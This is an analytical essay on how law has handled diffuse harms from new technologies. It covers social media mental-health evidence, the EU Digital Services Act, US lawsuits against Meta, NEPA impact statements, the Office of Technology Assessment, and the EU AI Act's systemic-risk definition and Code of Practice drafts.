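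The harms took longer to establish, because newspapers were losing readers before the web existed and the 2008 recession hit all advertising. To isolate Craigslist's effect, Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin compared papers that depended heavily on classified ads with those that depended on them less, before and after Craigslist arrived in each place. The dependent papers cut more newsroom staff, especially political editors, and published less about politics. This reduced coverage was associated with more party-line voting. The finished paper appeared in 2024, almost thirty years after Craigslist began as an email list. A legislator worried about local democracy in 1996 would have had to guess that the threat would come from free online classified ads.

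*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used a similar comparison to study Facebook. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and admitted the general public only in September 2006. The study combined the dates when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges with seventeen waves of a large student health survey from the surrounding years. It compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not.

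This design, called difference-in-differences, removes two sources of error. If students at demanding colleges are always more anxious, that difference exists both before and after Facebook arrives, so it cancels out. A recession that makes everyone more anxious also cancels out, because it affects both groups. The estimate could still be wrong if anxiety was already changing differently at the colleges that got early access. The researchers therefore tested whether the result held when they allowed each group of colleges its own trend. They also compared students at the same college, surveyed at the same time, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

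Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. On a standard depression scale, this is equivalent to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every 100. At a college with 10,000 students, that would be 200 more students with depression, and nobody could identify which cases Facebook had caused. The effects were particularly strong among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus or outside fraternities and sororities. Students also came to believe that others were drinking more. Braghieri and colleagues think social comparison is the most likely mechanism, and found no significant evidence that the site did harm by disrupting how students spent their time.

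One study estimates that Facebook explains about 24 per cent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, under what it calls relatively strong assumptions. I would not rely on that figure, given the study's limits.

Facebook in 2004 had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. The study therefore cannot measure the effects of the features that people now worry about most.

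Other evidence is mixed. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. Social media could seriously harm some teenagers and benefit others even if its average effect is near zero, but such a small average effect makes a general standard hard to justify.

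The evidence came nearly nineteen years after the event. Students had filled in the surveys in the 2000s, so an earlier study might have been possible, but no law required one. In the meantime, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022), the share of American adults using social media rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 79 per cent in 2019. The comparison also depended on Facebook's slow rollout, because once every college had it, there was no longer a group without it to compare against.

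### Europe's systemic risk assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, was the first major platform law to require regular study of effects like these. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design, functioning or use. These risks include illegal content and "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

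Companies must consider how their recommendation algorithms, advertising systems and moderation contribute to each risk. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce it, pay for an independent audit, and publish the results. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act later adopted the term "systemic risk" and relies partly on these assessments when a large platform builds an AI model into its service.

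The first companies completed their assessments in 2023 and published them in late 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of civil-society groups working with the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed the assessments and found that they focused more on what users post than on how the platforms are designed. A company could, for example, describe its rules against posts that promote eating disorders at length but say very little about infinite scrolling. The reviewers also complained that companies gave little data on whether their safeguards worked.

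Part of the reason is probably that companies already had staff to remove posts and statistics on removals, thanks to laws like NetzDG. Companies also make their money through design. And the DSA doesn't define how much damage to civic discourse is too much, so an auditor can more easily confirm that a company wrote an assessment than that its conclusion is right.

Enforcement has been uneven. The European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data. All three are much easier to verify than harm to democracy. The Commission's best-known investigation into civic discourse followed a specific event. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign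 on TikTok.

In February 2026, though, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommendation system could harm users' well-being. It also objected to the design itself. The finding is not a penalty, but it shows that a duty to assess diffuse effects can have some force.

### Age limits and addictive design

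Governments that doubted these assessments would protect children turned to a simpler rule. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. Teenagers can open new accounts, so this figure doesn't measure how many stopped using the platforms. In January 2026, France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15.

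Regulators can check whether a platform enforces an age limit without first settling how, or how much, its feed harms people. But the feed stays the same for everyone over the limit. In the United States, such rules face First Amendment challenges, though these are less likely to succeed than they were in 1997. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages.

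In the United States, pressure on social media companies to change their designs has come mainly through lawsuits. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued, and the states' case followed 2021 newspaper reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, knew Instagram could harm teenagers, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Section 230 protects companies from liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs concentrated on features such as autoplay.

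In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Both companies have appealed.

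New Mexico instead sued Meta under its consumer protection law and for public nuisance. A jury found thousands of violations of the consumer law, which brought a $375 million penalty. *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention on the nuisance claim. Public nuisance law deals with harm to a community, so the state did not have to trace each teenager's illness to a particular feature. The judge also ordered changes to the platforms, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal. The state's attorney general complained that the consumer law dated from 1970 and "was built for a totally different economy" (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026).

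Later that month Meta settled with nearly all the other states for up to $17 billion over ten years. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., no visible like counts, and no cosmetic-surgery filters. Only a parent can lift the time limits, and an independent auditor will monitor compliance.

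The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. This clause addresses the structural problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, in which one company's restraint achieves little because its users go elsewhere. Legislators could have imposed the same limit on every platform without Meta's agreement.

Snap, TikTok, YouTube and Meta have also settled individual cases, reaching agreements with two teenage plaintiffs in the weeks up to 2 November 2026. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences but fear juries. He points especially to the difficulty of showing that a specific feature caused a plaintiff's harm. Settlements set no precedent and involve no admission of liability, so there is still little law on addictive design despite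 the sums involved.

The largest award of the year was for deception rather than addiction. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy, in a case that arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Jurors had found more than 43 million violations (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta expects to win on appeal. A court can count false statements and multiply a penalty by their number, but nobody has yet found a way to do this for harms such as teenagers' lost sleep.

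### Rules that came after launch

Most of these laws are an imperfect guide to pre-deployment AI rules, because they came after the products they governed. Facebook was eighteen years old when the EU adopted the DSA. Nobody needed approval to open a social network in 2004, so the history shows which harms lawmakers took up first, but not whether an approval process would have covered bad posts and ignored mental health.

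Waiting is also less risky with a platform than with some AI models. Meta can remove like counts from every teenager's account with a software update, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

The DSA has one rule that applies before launch. A platform must complete a risk assessment before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks in Article 34, which include harm to mental well-being. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that let adults earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange them for gift vouchers. The Commission asked for the risk assessment. When TikTok did not produce it by the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards programme as potentially addictive.

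TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The Commission never had to prove that the app had addicted anyone, because the law named that effect and allowed the Commission to stop the launch while it waited for the missing study.

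## Environmental impact statements: a law that requires advance study of diffuse effects

The United States required advance study of broad social effects before the EU did. The requirement has applied to some decisions since 1 January 1970, when the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA) took effect. *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, calls it the first federal statute to use impact statements. Congress had diffuse change in mind. The Act's opening section lists population growth, "high-density urbanization", industrial expansion and new technology, and aims to meet the social and economic needs of future generations.

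NEPA is the best available test of whether advance rules can cover diffuse change. It has covered some, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed the range of effects that agencies must study.

### From proposal to statement

The duty falls on federal agencies, not companies. It begins when an agency proposes a major federal action, which the Act now defines as one under "substantial Federal control and responsibility". Examples include building a dam and licensing a private company's nuclear reactor. The Act excludes private projects with little or no federal money or involvement, as well as decisions in which the agency has no discretion.

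The agency then decides how closely to study the action's effects. If the action belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect, such as routine maintenance, the agency can apply a "categorical exclusion" and end its review. If it expects no significant effect from some other action, or is unsure, it writes a short environmental assessment. If it reasonably foresees a significant effect on "the quality of the human environment", it must write a full environmental impact statement.

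The agency announces the statement, asks the public for comments, and consults other agencies with relevant expertise. The statement must cover:

- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects, including harms that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing
- the relationship between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity
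- any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

A company that wants a permit may write the statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for its contents.

Once an agency has completed its environmental impact statement, it may still choose the most harmful option. In a 1989 case about a ski resort planned for national forest land in Washington State, the Supreme Court wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire local herd of mule deer would be lost, provided it had studied and disclosed that loss. Congress had a practical reason to require only study and disclosure, since the National Environmental Policy Act applies to every federal agency and no general standard could settle how to weigh a herd of deer against a ski resort. The Act's supporters expected officials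 to make better choices if they had to examine the harm and the alternatives in public. Opponents of a project can also sue, and a court can set aside the approval until the agency corrects its study.

### Which effects count

Courts often read the Act broadly at first. In the 1970s California planned an interchange on Interstate 80, in farmland near Davis, to open the area to industry. Highway officials decided it needed no impact statement. In *City of Davis v. Coleman* (1975), a federal appeals court ordered them to write one. Because the interchange was meant to bring growth, officials had to study the effects of that growth.

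In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that NEPA created, put similar requirements into regulations for all agencies. Agencies had to consider indirect effects, including changes in land use and population density, and cumulative effects, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". This description of cumulative effects is close to a definition of diffuse change. It stayed in the regulations until 2025, except for a gap between 2020 and 2022.

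The Supreme Court set its first major limit on which indirect effects agencies must study in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. When regulators considered restarting the undamaged reactor, a residents' group argued that this would cause severe psychological harm and damage the cohesion of nearby communities. An appeals court told the regulators to study these effects, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice William Rehnquist accepted that health can include psychological health, but he required "a reasonably close causal relationship" between the effect and a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress would come from the risk of another accident, which he did not consider a physical change.

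Rehnquist gave an example with much wider consequences, in which the federal health department imposed rules so strict that many adequate hospitals had to close and sick people could no longer afford care. The department would not have to write an impact statement about the resulting deaths, because they would not follow from a change in the physical environment. "The gravity of harm does not change its character," he wrote. A purely social harm therefore does not trigger a statement, however large it is.

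*Psychological harm after PANE*, an article on the decision, argues that agencies must still generally consider psychological effects. Justice William Brennan's concurrence supports a version of this view, since he distinguished distress at a perceived risk from distress caused by directly sensing a change in one's surroundings.

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal truck-safety agency could issue new safety rules for Mexican carriers without studying the exhaust from their trucks' journeys through the United States. The agency had studied the exhaust and noise from extra roadside inspections. The President planned to lift a moratorium on the carriers, but Congress had barred the agency from processing their applications before it issued the rules, so the trucks could not enter until it acted. The Court still found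 that the agency was not a "legally relevant" cause of their pollution, because it had no power to keep out carriers that met the safety requirements.

FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Decision to Let Mexican Trucks Roll* objects that the causal connection was close. The objection has force, but so does the Court's reply that a study can't improve a decision the agency has no power to make. Nobody therefore had to study the trucks' exhaust, since the President, who did have a choice, isn't an agency under the Act.

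*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) resembled the Davis case. A coalition of Utah counties wanted a railway of about 85 miles, mainly to carry crude oil towards distant refineries. The Surface Transportation Board wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages but did not study in detail the extra drilling at one end or the extra refining at the other, some of it near already heavily polluted Gulf Coast communities. An appeals court thought the Board should have studied these effects in detail, since everyone agreed that the railway's purpose was to expand oil production.

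The Supreme Court reversed by 8 votes to 0. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the majority held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place, even if it can foresee those effects. Courts must also defer to an agency's reasonable choice about how broad its study should be. Three justices would have ruled on the narrower ground that the Board could not have rejected the railway because of what it would carry. The Research Service thinks the majority's focus on "the project at hand" may weaken the study of cumulative effects, though the opinion leaves some room for it. Law360 reported that within two months, lower courts and agencies were beginning to follow the ruling.

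In these three decisions, the Court asked whether the effect was physical, whether the agency could prevent it, and whether it belonged to the project under review. None of the decisions depended on the effect being unforeseeable.

### Jobs and communities

In the mid-1970s the Army decided to cut back a depot in Lexington, Kentucky, which would eliminate more than 2,600 local jobs. Opponents sued to make the Army prepare an impact statement. In *Breckinridge v. Rumsfeld* (1976), a federal appeals court refused to require one, writing that "NEPA is not a national employment act."

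Under the 1978 regulations, economic or social effects could not by themselves require a statement. But an agency already writing one had to discuss any social and economic effects interrelated with the physical ones. Agencies often do this in shorter reviews too, and even the truck-safety agency's assessment had covered "socioeconomic factors". A statement on a new highway may therefore include a chapter on local employment, but the loss of a town's largest employer would not by itself require a statement.

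Those regulations no longer exist. CEQ had issued them under an executive order from President Carter. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that CEQ had no authority to bind other agencies, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, and CEQ removed the regulations that April and made the removal final in January 2026. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) counts about 108,000 public submissions, roughly 90,000 of them form letters, and CEQ made no changes in response.

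The Act remains in force, and agencies now apply their own procedures, many of which they rewrote in the summer of 2025. CEQ still issues non-binding guidance. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) describes the September 2025 version, under which agencies need not analyse effects from separate projects or effects outside their regulatory authority. An agency that wants to study jobs or urban growth can probably still do so, but opponents will find it much harder to force an unwilling agency to do so.

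### Length, delay and lawsuits

Most reviews are brief. CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) puts full statements at about 1 per cent of the total. Zapatka and Landau's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that agencies had used a categorical exclusion in 91 per cent of about 32,000 reviews of energy projects.

The median length of a full statement peaked at 490 pages in 2016, according to the R Street Institute's *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays*. In 2023 Congress set a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex actions, not counting appendices. Of the later energy statements that Zapatka and Landau examined, 35 per cent still exceeded 300 pages. Congress also set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend. The median time to finish a statement had already been falling, from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Of the 1,903 statements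 in CEQ's data, 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

Few reviews lead to lawsuits. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that opponents challenge about one decision in 450. Plaintiffs commonly allege that an agency used too little data, ignored indirect or cumulative effects, or considered too few alternatives, according to *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (Hart 2022). The Breakthrough Institute, which favours lighter environmental review, found that agencies won about 80 per cent of the appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. No NEPA challenge has ever succeeded in the Supreme Court, according to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

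The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the Act, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. But averages don't capture the full burden of review, because an official who doesn't know which statement will end up in court has a reason to make every statement longer, and developers may abandon projects before anyone counts them as delayed.

### Whether statements change decisions

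The evidence on whether impact statements change decisions is weaker than the evidence on page counts, because nobody can observe the same dam with and without a statement. Some individual cases are clear. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told a House committee "thank God for NEPA", because the review had given him time to resist pressure to choose a reactor technology for making tritium, a component of nuclear weapons. He thought the choice would have been a mistake.

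A more common effect is harder to see in the statistics. An agency that wants to avoid writing a full statement can change a project until it no longer expects a significant impact, for instance by moving a road away from a wetland. The project is then recorded as a short assessment, although the prospect of a full statement may have improved it. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service and concluded that the process worked best when an agency had environmental specialists on its staff and well-informed critics outside.

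The forecasts have a poor record. In the 1980s, Paul Culhane and two colleagues checked 239 predictions from 29 impact statements. Few were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to what happened, and many were too vague to check. NEPA generally doesn't require agencies to check afterwards whether their predictions were right. I think NEPA improves many projects in small ways, mainly by exposing them to objections early, and that its value depends less on accurate prediction than its supporters once hoped.

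### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress also tried studying technology without tying the studies to any approval decision. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office, and congressional committees requested most of its studies.

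OTA could study the effects that NEPA leaves out, and it did not need a physical project to do so. *Automation of America's Offices* (1985) examined how computers might affect clerical employment, working from home, and the movement of data entry overseas.

But OTA had no power to delay anything. A company could sell office computers without waiting for the report, and Congress could ignore it. Congress did sometimes listen. OTA reported in 1983 that there was little scientific support for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. But a major study often took well over a year, which critics thought was too slow for legislation. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, Congress stopped funding the office, which had cost about $20 million a year. It closed in September 1995 after producing some 750 reports. The Government Accountability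 Office now does similar work for Congress on a smaller scale.

### A decision, a project and a place

An impact statement was possible for the Davis interchange because federal officials had to approve the project, engineers had drawn up the plans, and everyone knew which fields it would cover. Because officials knew the site, they could work out whom to consult and what to measure before construction began.

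NEPA review depends on a federal decision, even for technologies with obvious physical effects. Zapatka and Landau note that about 95 per cent of installed solar capacity in the United States is on private land, where projects generally need no federal decision that would require a review. An American company likewise needs no federal approval to release an AI model. Congress could require a licence, which would give the licensing agency a decision to study. But under *Metropolitan Edison* the agency would still have to find a change in the physical environment, so a law meant to cover employment would need different wording. Later proposals for AI impact assessments include attempts at such wording.

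Of the things an environmental impact statement depends on, an AI release comes closest to having a defined project. It involves a particular model and usually a launch date, so developers can test for dangerous capabilities beforehand. But an assessor would need to examine more than the model. A highway interchange does roughly what the drawings show, whereas customers decide how to use a model after they get it, and the developer may replace it within months. The comparison with doing nothing is also harder to make. If officials refuse an interchange, the land probably stays as it is, but if one developer holds back a model, employers may buy a competitor's.

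There is no single town in which to hold a hearing on the release of an AI model, because the accountants whose work it changes live all over the country. If the data centre that runs the model needs federal land or a federal permit, an agency may have to study the centre's noise and water use. By the reasoning in Rehnquist's hospital example, the agency would not have to study the model's effects on the accountants.

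## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not require, as Rehnquist did, that a harm follow from a change in the physical environment. Companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include harm to "the society as a whole". Those words alone might require a developer to study how its model will affect junior accountants, but another phrase in the same definition lets the developer avoid this.

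The Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a tool for sorting job applications. The duty to assess systemic risk applies to models that the Act classes as posing such risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others using criteria that include the number of users.

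### The definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the harm has to come from something only frontier models can do. Guiding a novice through the hardest steps of making a nerve agent could qualify, but drafting routine contracts probably wouldn't, because older and cheaper models can do it too.

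The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The reach criterion fits harms that arise because millions of people use a model. Negligence law also uses foreseeability, but it usually excludes purely economic loss. The Act has no such exclusion here, so a fall in graduate hiring could count.

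The negative effects may be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer, through the firms that build products on the model, to their customers. A model built into the accounting software of several thousand employers easily meets this condition.

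Most of the definition therefore fits diffuse change quite well, except for the required link to frontier capabilities. How much of a barrier that link is depends on how one describes the capability, much as foreseeability in Clarence Morris's complaint depended on how one described the accident. Many models can reconcile accounts, but far fewer can do a junior accountant's work for a whole day without supervision. A harm that follows from this second ability might be as specific to the frontier as a cyberattack is. The Act gives no rule for choosing between the descriptions.

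Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, negative effects on democratic processes and economic security, and harmful bias. It does not mention jobs. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

### Four versions of the risk list

The Act provides for a code of practice to make the duty more concrete. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

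In November 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The draft's entry on manipulation included some diffuse harms, such as loss of trust in the media and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which can happen without anyone intending it. Signatories could add further risks, and the suggestions included risks to economic stability, environmental resources and human agency. The draft also allowed for risks that build up gradually and have no clear actor behind them, which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk.

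The second draft, of December 2024, merged automated AI research into loss of control, leaving five risks, including discrimination. It put other risks on a separate list of "additional risks for consideration". *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) dates this two-tier approach to the second draft, while *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces it to the first. The first draft already separated the risks that signatories "will" treat as systemic from those they "may" add. The second draft was stricter in that signatories committed to considering the additional risks.

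The second draft also explained how the experts had chosen the main risks. They looked for harms that arrive quickly, are hard to reverse, and can come from a small group of people or a few events. They also asked whether a model's developer could assess the risk. A sudden attack meets all these criteria, while a slow change in hiring meets few of them. The draft no longer mentioned gradual risks.

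Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) cut the main list of risks to four and moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". The entry on manipulation no longer mentioned elections or public debate. The draft also replaced economic stability with "financial system stability", which suggests a bank run more than a weak job market, and dropped human agency. It required companies to define risk tiers (the thresholds at which they must add safeguards) only for the four main risks.

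The final version, of July 2025, restored some of what the third draft had removed:

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Jobs | Democratic processes | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | Not named; may consider economic stability | Under manipulation, and among risks to consider | May consider |
| December 2024 | Five | Not named; must consider economic stability | Under manipulation, and among risks to consider | Must consider |
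| March 2025 | Four | Not named; financial stability on the optional list | Optional list only | Optional list |
| July 2025 | Four | Not named; economic security is an example | Under manipulation, and as an example | An example |

### The final appendix

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) replaced the optional list with the five types of harm in the Act, from public health to society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list of possible risks. These include risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. Concentration of power also appears, for the first time in any version.

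Torchio and Goodger welcomed this version because, in their reading, it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. But Appendix 1.4 still separately lists four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

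Unless a risk is one of the four specified, the company first decides whether it is systemic. To qualify, the risk must be specific to frontier capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The company must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks, based on what the model can do. It may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

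The Code still ranks some risks above others, though less strongly than the third draft did. Companies must now consider the longer list of risks. If a company identifies a risk to democratic processes as systemic, for example, it must do nearly the same work on that risk as on the risk of a cyberattack, and must withhold the model until the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer asks whether its next model will lead firms to stop hiring junior accountants. Economic security is among the Code's examples of risks, so the developer can reasonably list this as a possible risk. But because last year's models could already reconcile accounts, it concludes that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. It explains this reasoning in its report to the EU's AI Office and does not assess the risk further.

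If the developer identified the risk as systemic, some of the Code's methods would be useful. Samwald and colleagues suggest surveys, forecasts, community consultations and monitoring after release. Their suggested safeguards would help less, because a filter would have no reason to block an employer's request to reconcile accounts. A staged release, though, might give workers more time.

The Code also makes gradual change easy to miss. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different risk scenario. That makes sense for nerve agents, since a model that is no more capable than its predecessor gives an attacker little extra help. But job losses can grow while capabilities stay the same, because more firms adopt the model.

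The AI Office also has little time to catch an omission. Torchio and Goodger point out that companies need to send it their full reports only when they release a model. They want companies to share interim reports earlier, since regulators may otherwise learn of a danger too late. The public gets summaries at most, so outsiders can't easily tell how many developers have treated an effect on society as a systemic risk.

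### Frontier capabilities and other laws

The sharpest dispute over the list came after the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the experts had applied the capability test twice. The Act uses capabilities to decide which models are covered, and the draft used them again to decide which of a covered model's risks matter. CDT argued that a model underlying thousands of products can amplify an old harm through scale alone.

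The politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible commissioner that voluntary assessment of risks to rights and democracy "was never the intention". They argued that once a model is covered, its developer must assess every systemic risk it poses, as large platforms must under the Digital Services Act.

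One answer the experts gave, in a statement published with the final *Safety & Security Chapter*, was that the link to frontier capabilities is the core of the Act's definition. The chairs and vice-chairs who signed the statement had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and they asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. The experts' other answer, in the third draft, was that the risks removed from the main list were serious but "better addressed" elsewhere, either in the AI Act's rules on systems or in EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

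The experts have the stronger case on the wording. In Article 3(65), "specific to" describes the risk itself, and a separate article already sets the test for which models are covered. The negotiators can cite Recital 110 and their own account of what they meant, but courts give more weight to an article than to either. Discrimination could still fit the definition. CDT cites research which found that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so this harm may grow with capability.

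The argument that other rules cover these risks is weaker, and CDT finds gaps in each. The AI Act's rules on systems may not apply to a product built on a frontier model, because many products fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Where they do apply, the product's maker must manage only risks that it can reduce through its own design or by providing technical information, which may exclude a bias in another company's model. The platform law requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The digital markets law covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case.

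CDT was defending rights, and its argument is mostly about gaps in laws that do address discrimination or privacy. The experts' answer is even weaker for employment, because none of the laws they named, including the AI Act's own rules on employment, requires anyone to study how many jobs a model will replace.

### Hiring decisions and the number of jobs

The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose. Annex III lists these purposes. The employment group covers systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems that help decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance.

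Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The provider usually certifies its own compliance, as American carmakers do under the 1966 safety act. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These firm pre-deployment duties address a real danger, because a biased hiring filter used by thousands of firms could reject the same people for many jobs.

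But the duties concern how a system treats a particular applicant or employee. Suppose an accountancy firm cuts its graduate intake from forty to ten because AI bookkeeping software now does the routine work. If the firm uses AI to choose the ten, the maker of the selection tool must check whether it unfairly rejects women or older applicants. The bookkeeping software is not high-risk under the employment category, because it makes no decision about any worker. The Act does not regulate the firm's decision to hire fewer graduates.

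The purpose of the category explains this. The Act's recitals justify it by citing the effect of such systems on people's careers and livelihoods, and the danger of repeating old patterns of discrimination. One can identify the system, the decision and the person affected in each of these harms. But most of the graduates whom the firm never recruited did not apply, so they have no decision to challenge.

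The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. As CDT notes, this applies only to public authorities and certain private bodies, so an ordinary accountancy firm would be exempt. Even a public employer would only have to assess how the selection tool affects the people it evaluates, and would not have to count the jobs that other software had made unnecessary.

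### The Digital Omnibus

The employment rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment grew out of a Commission package of November 2025. Rules for the purposes in Annex III, including employment, education and credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028.

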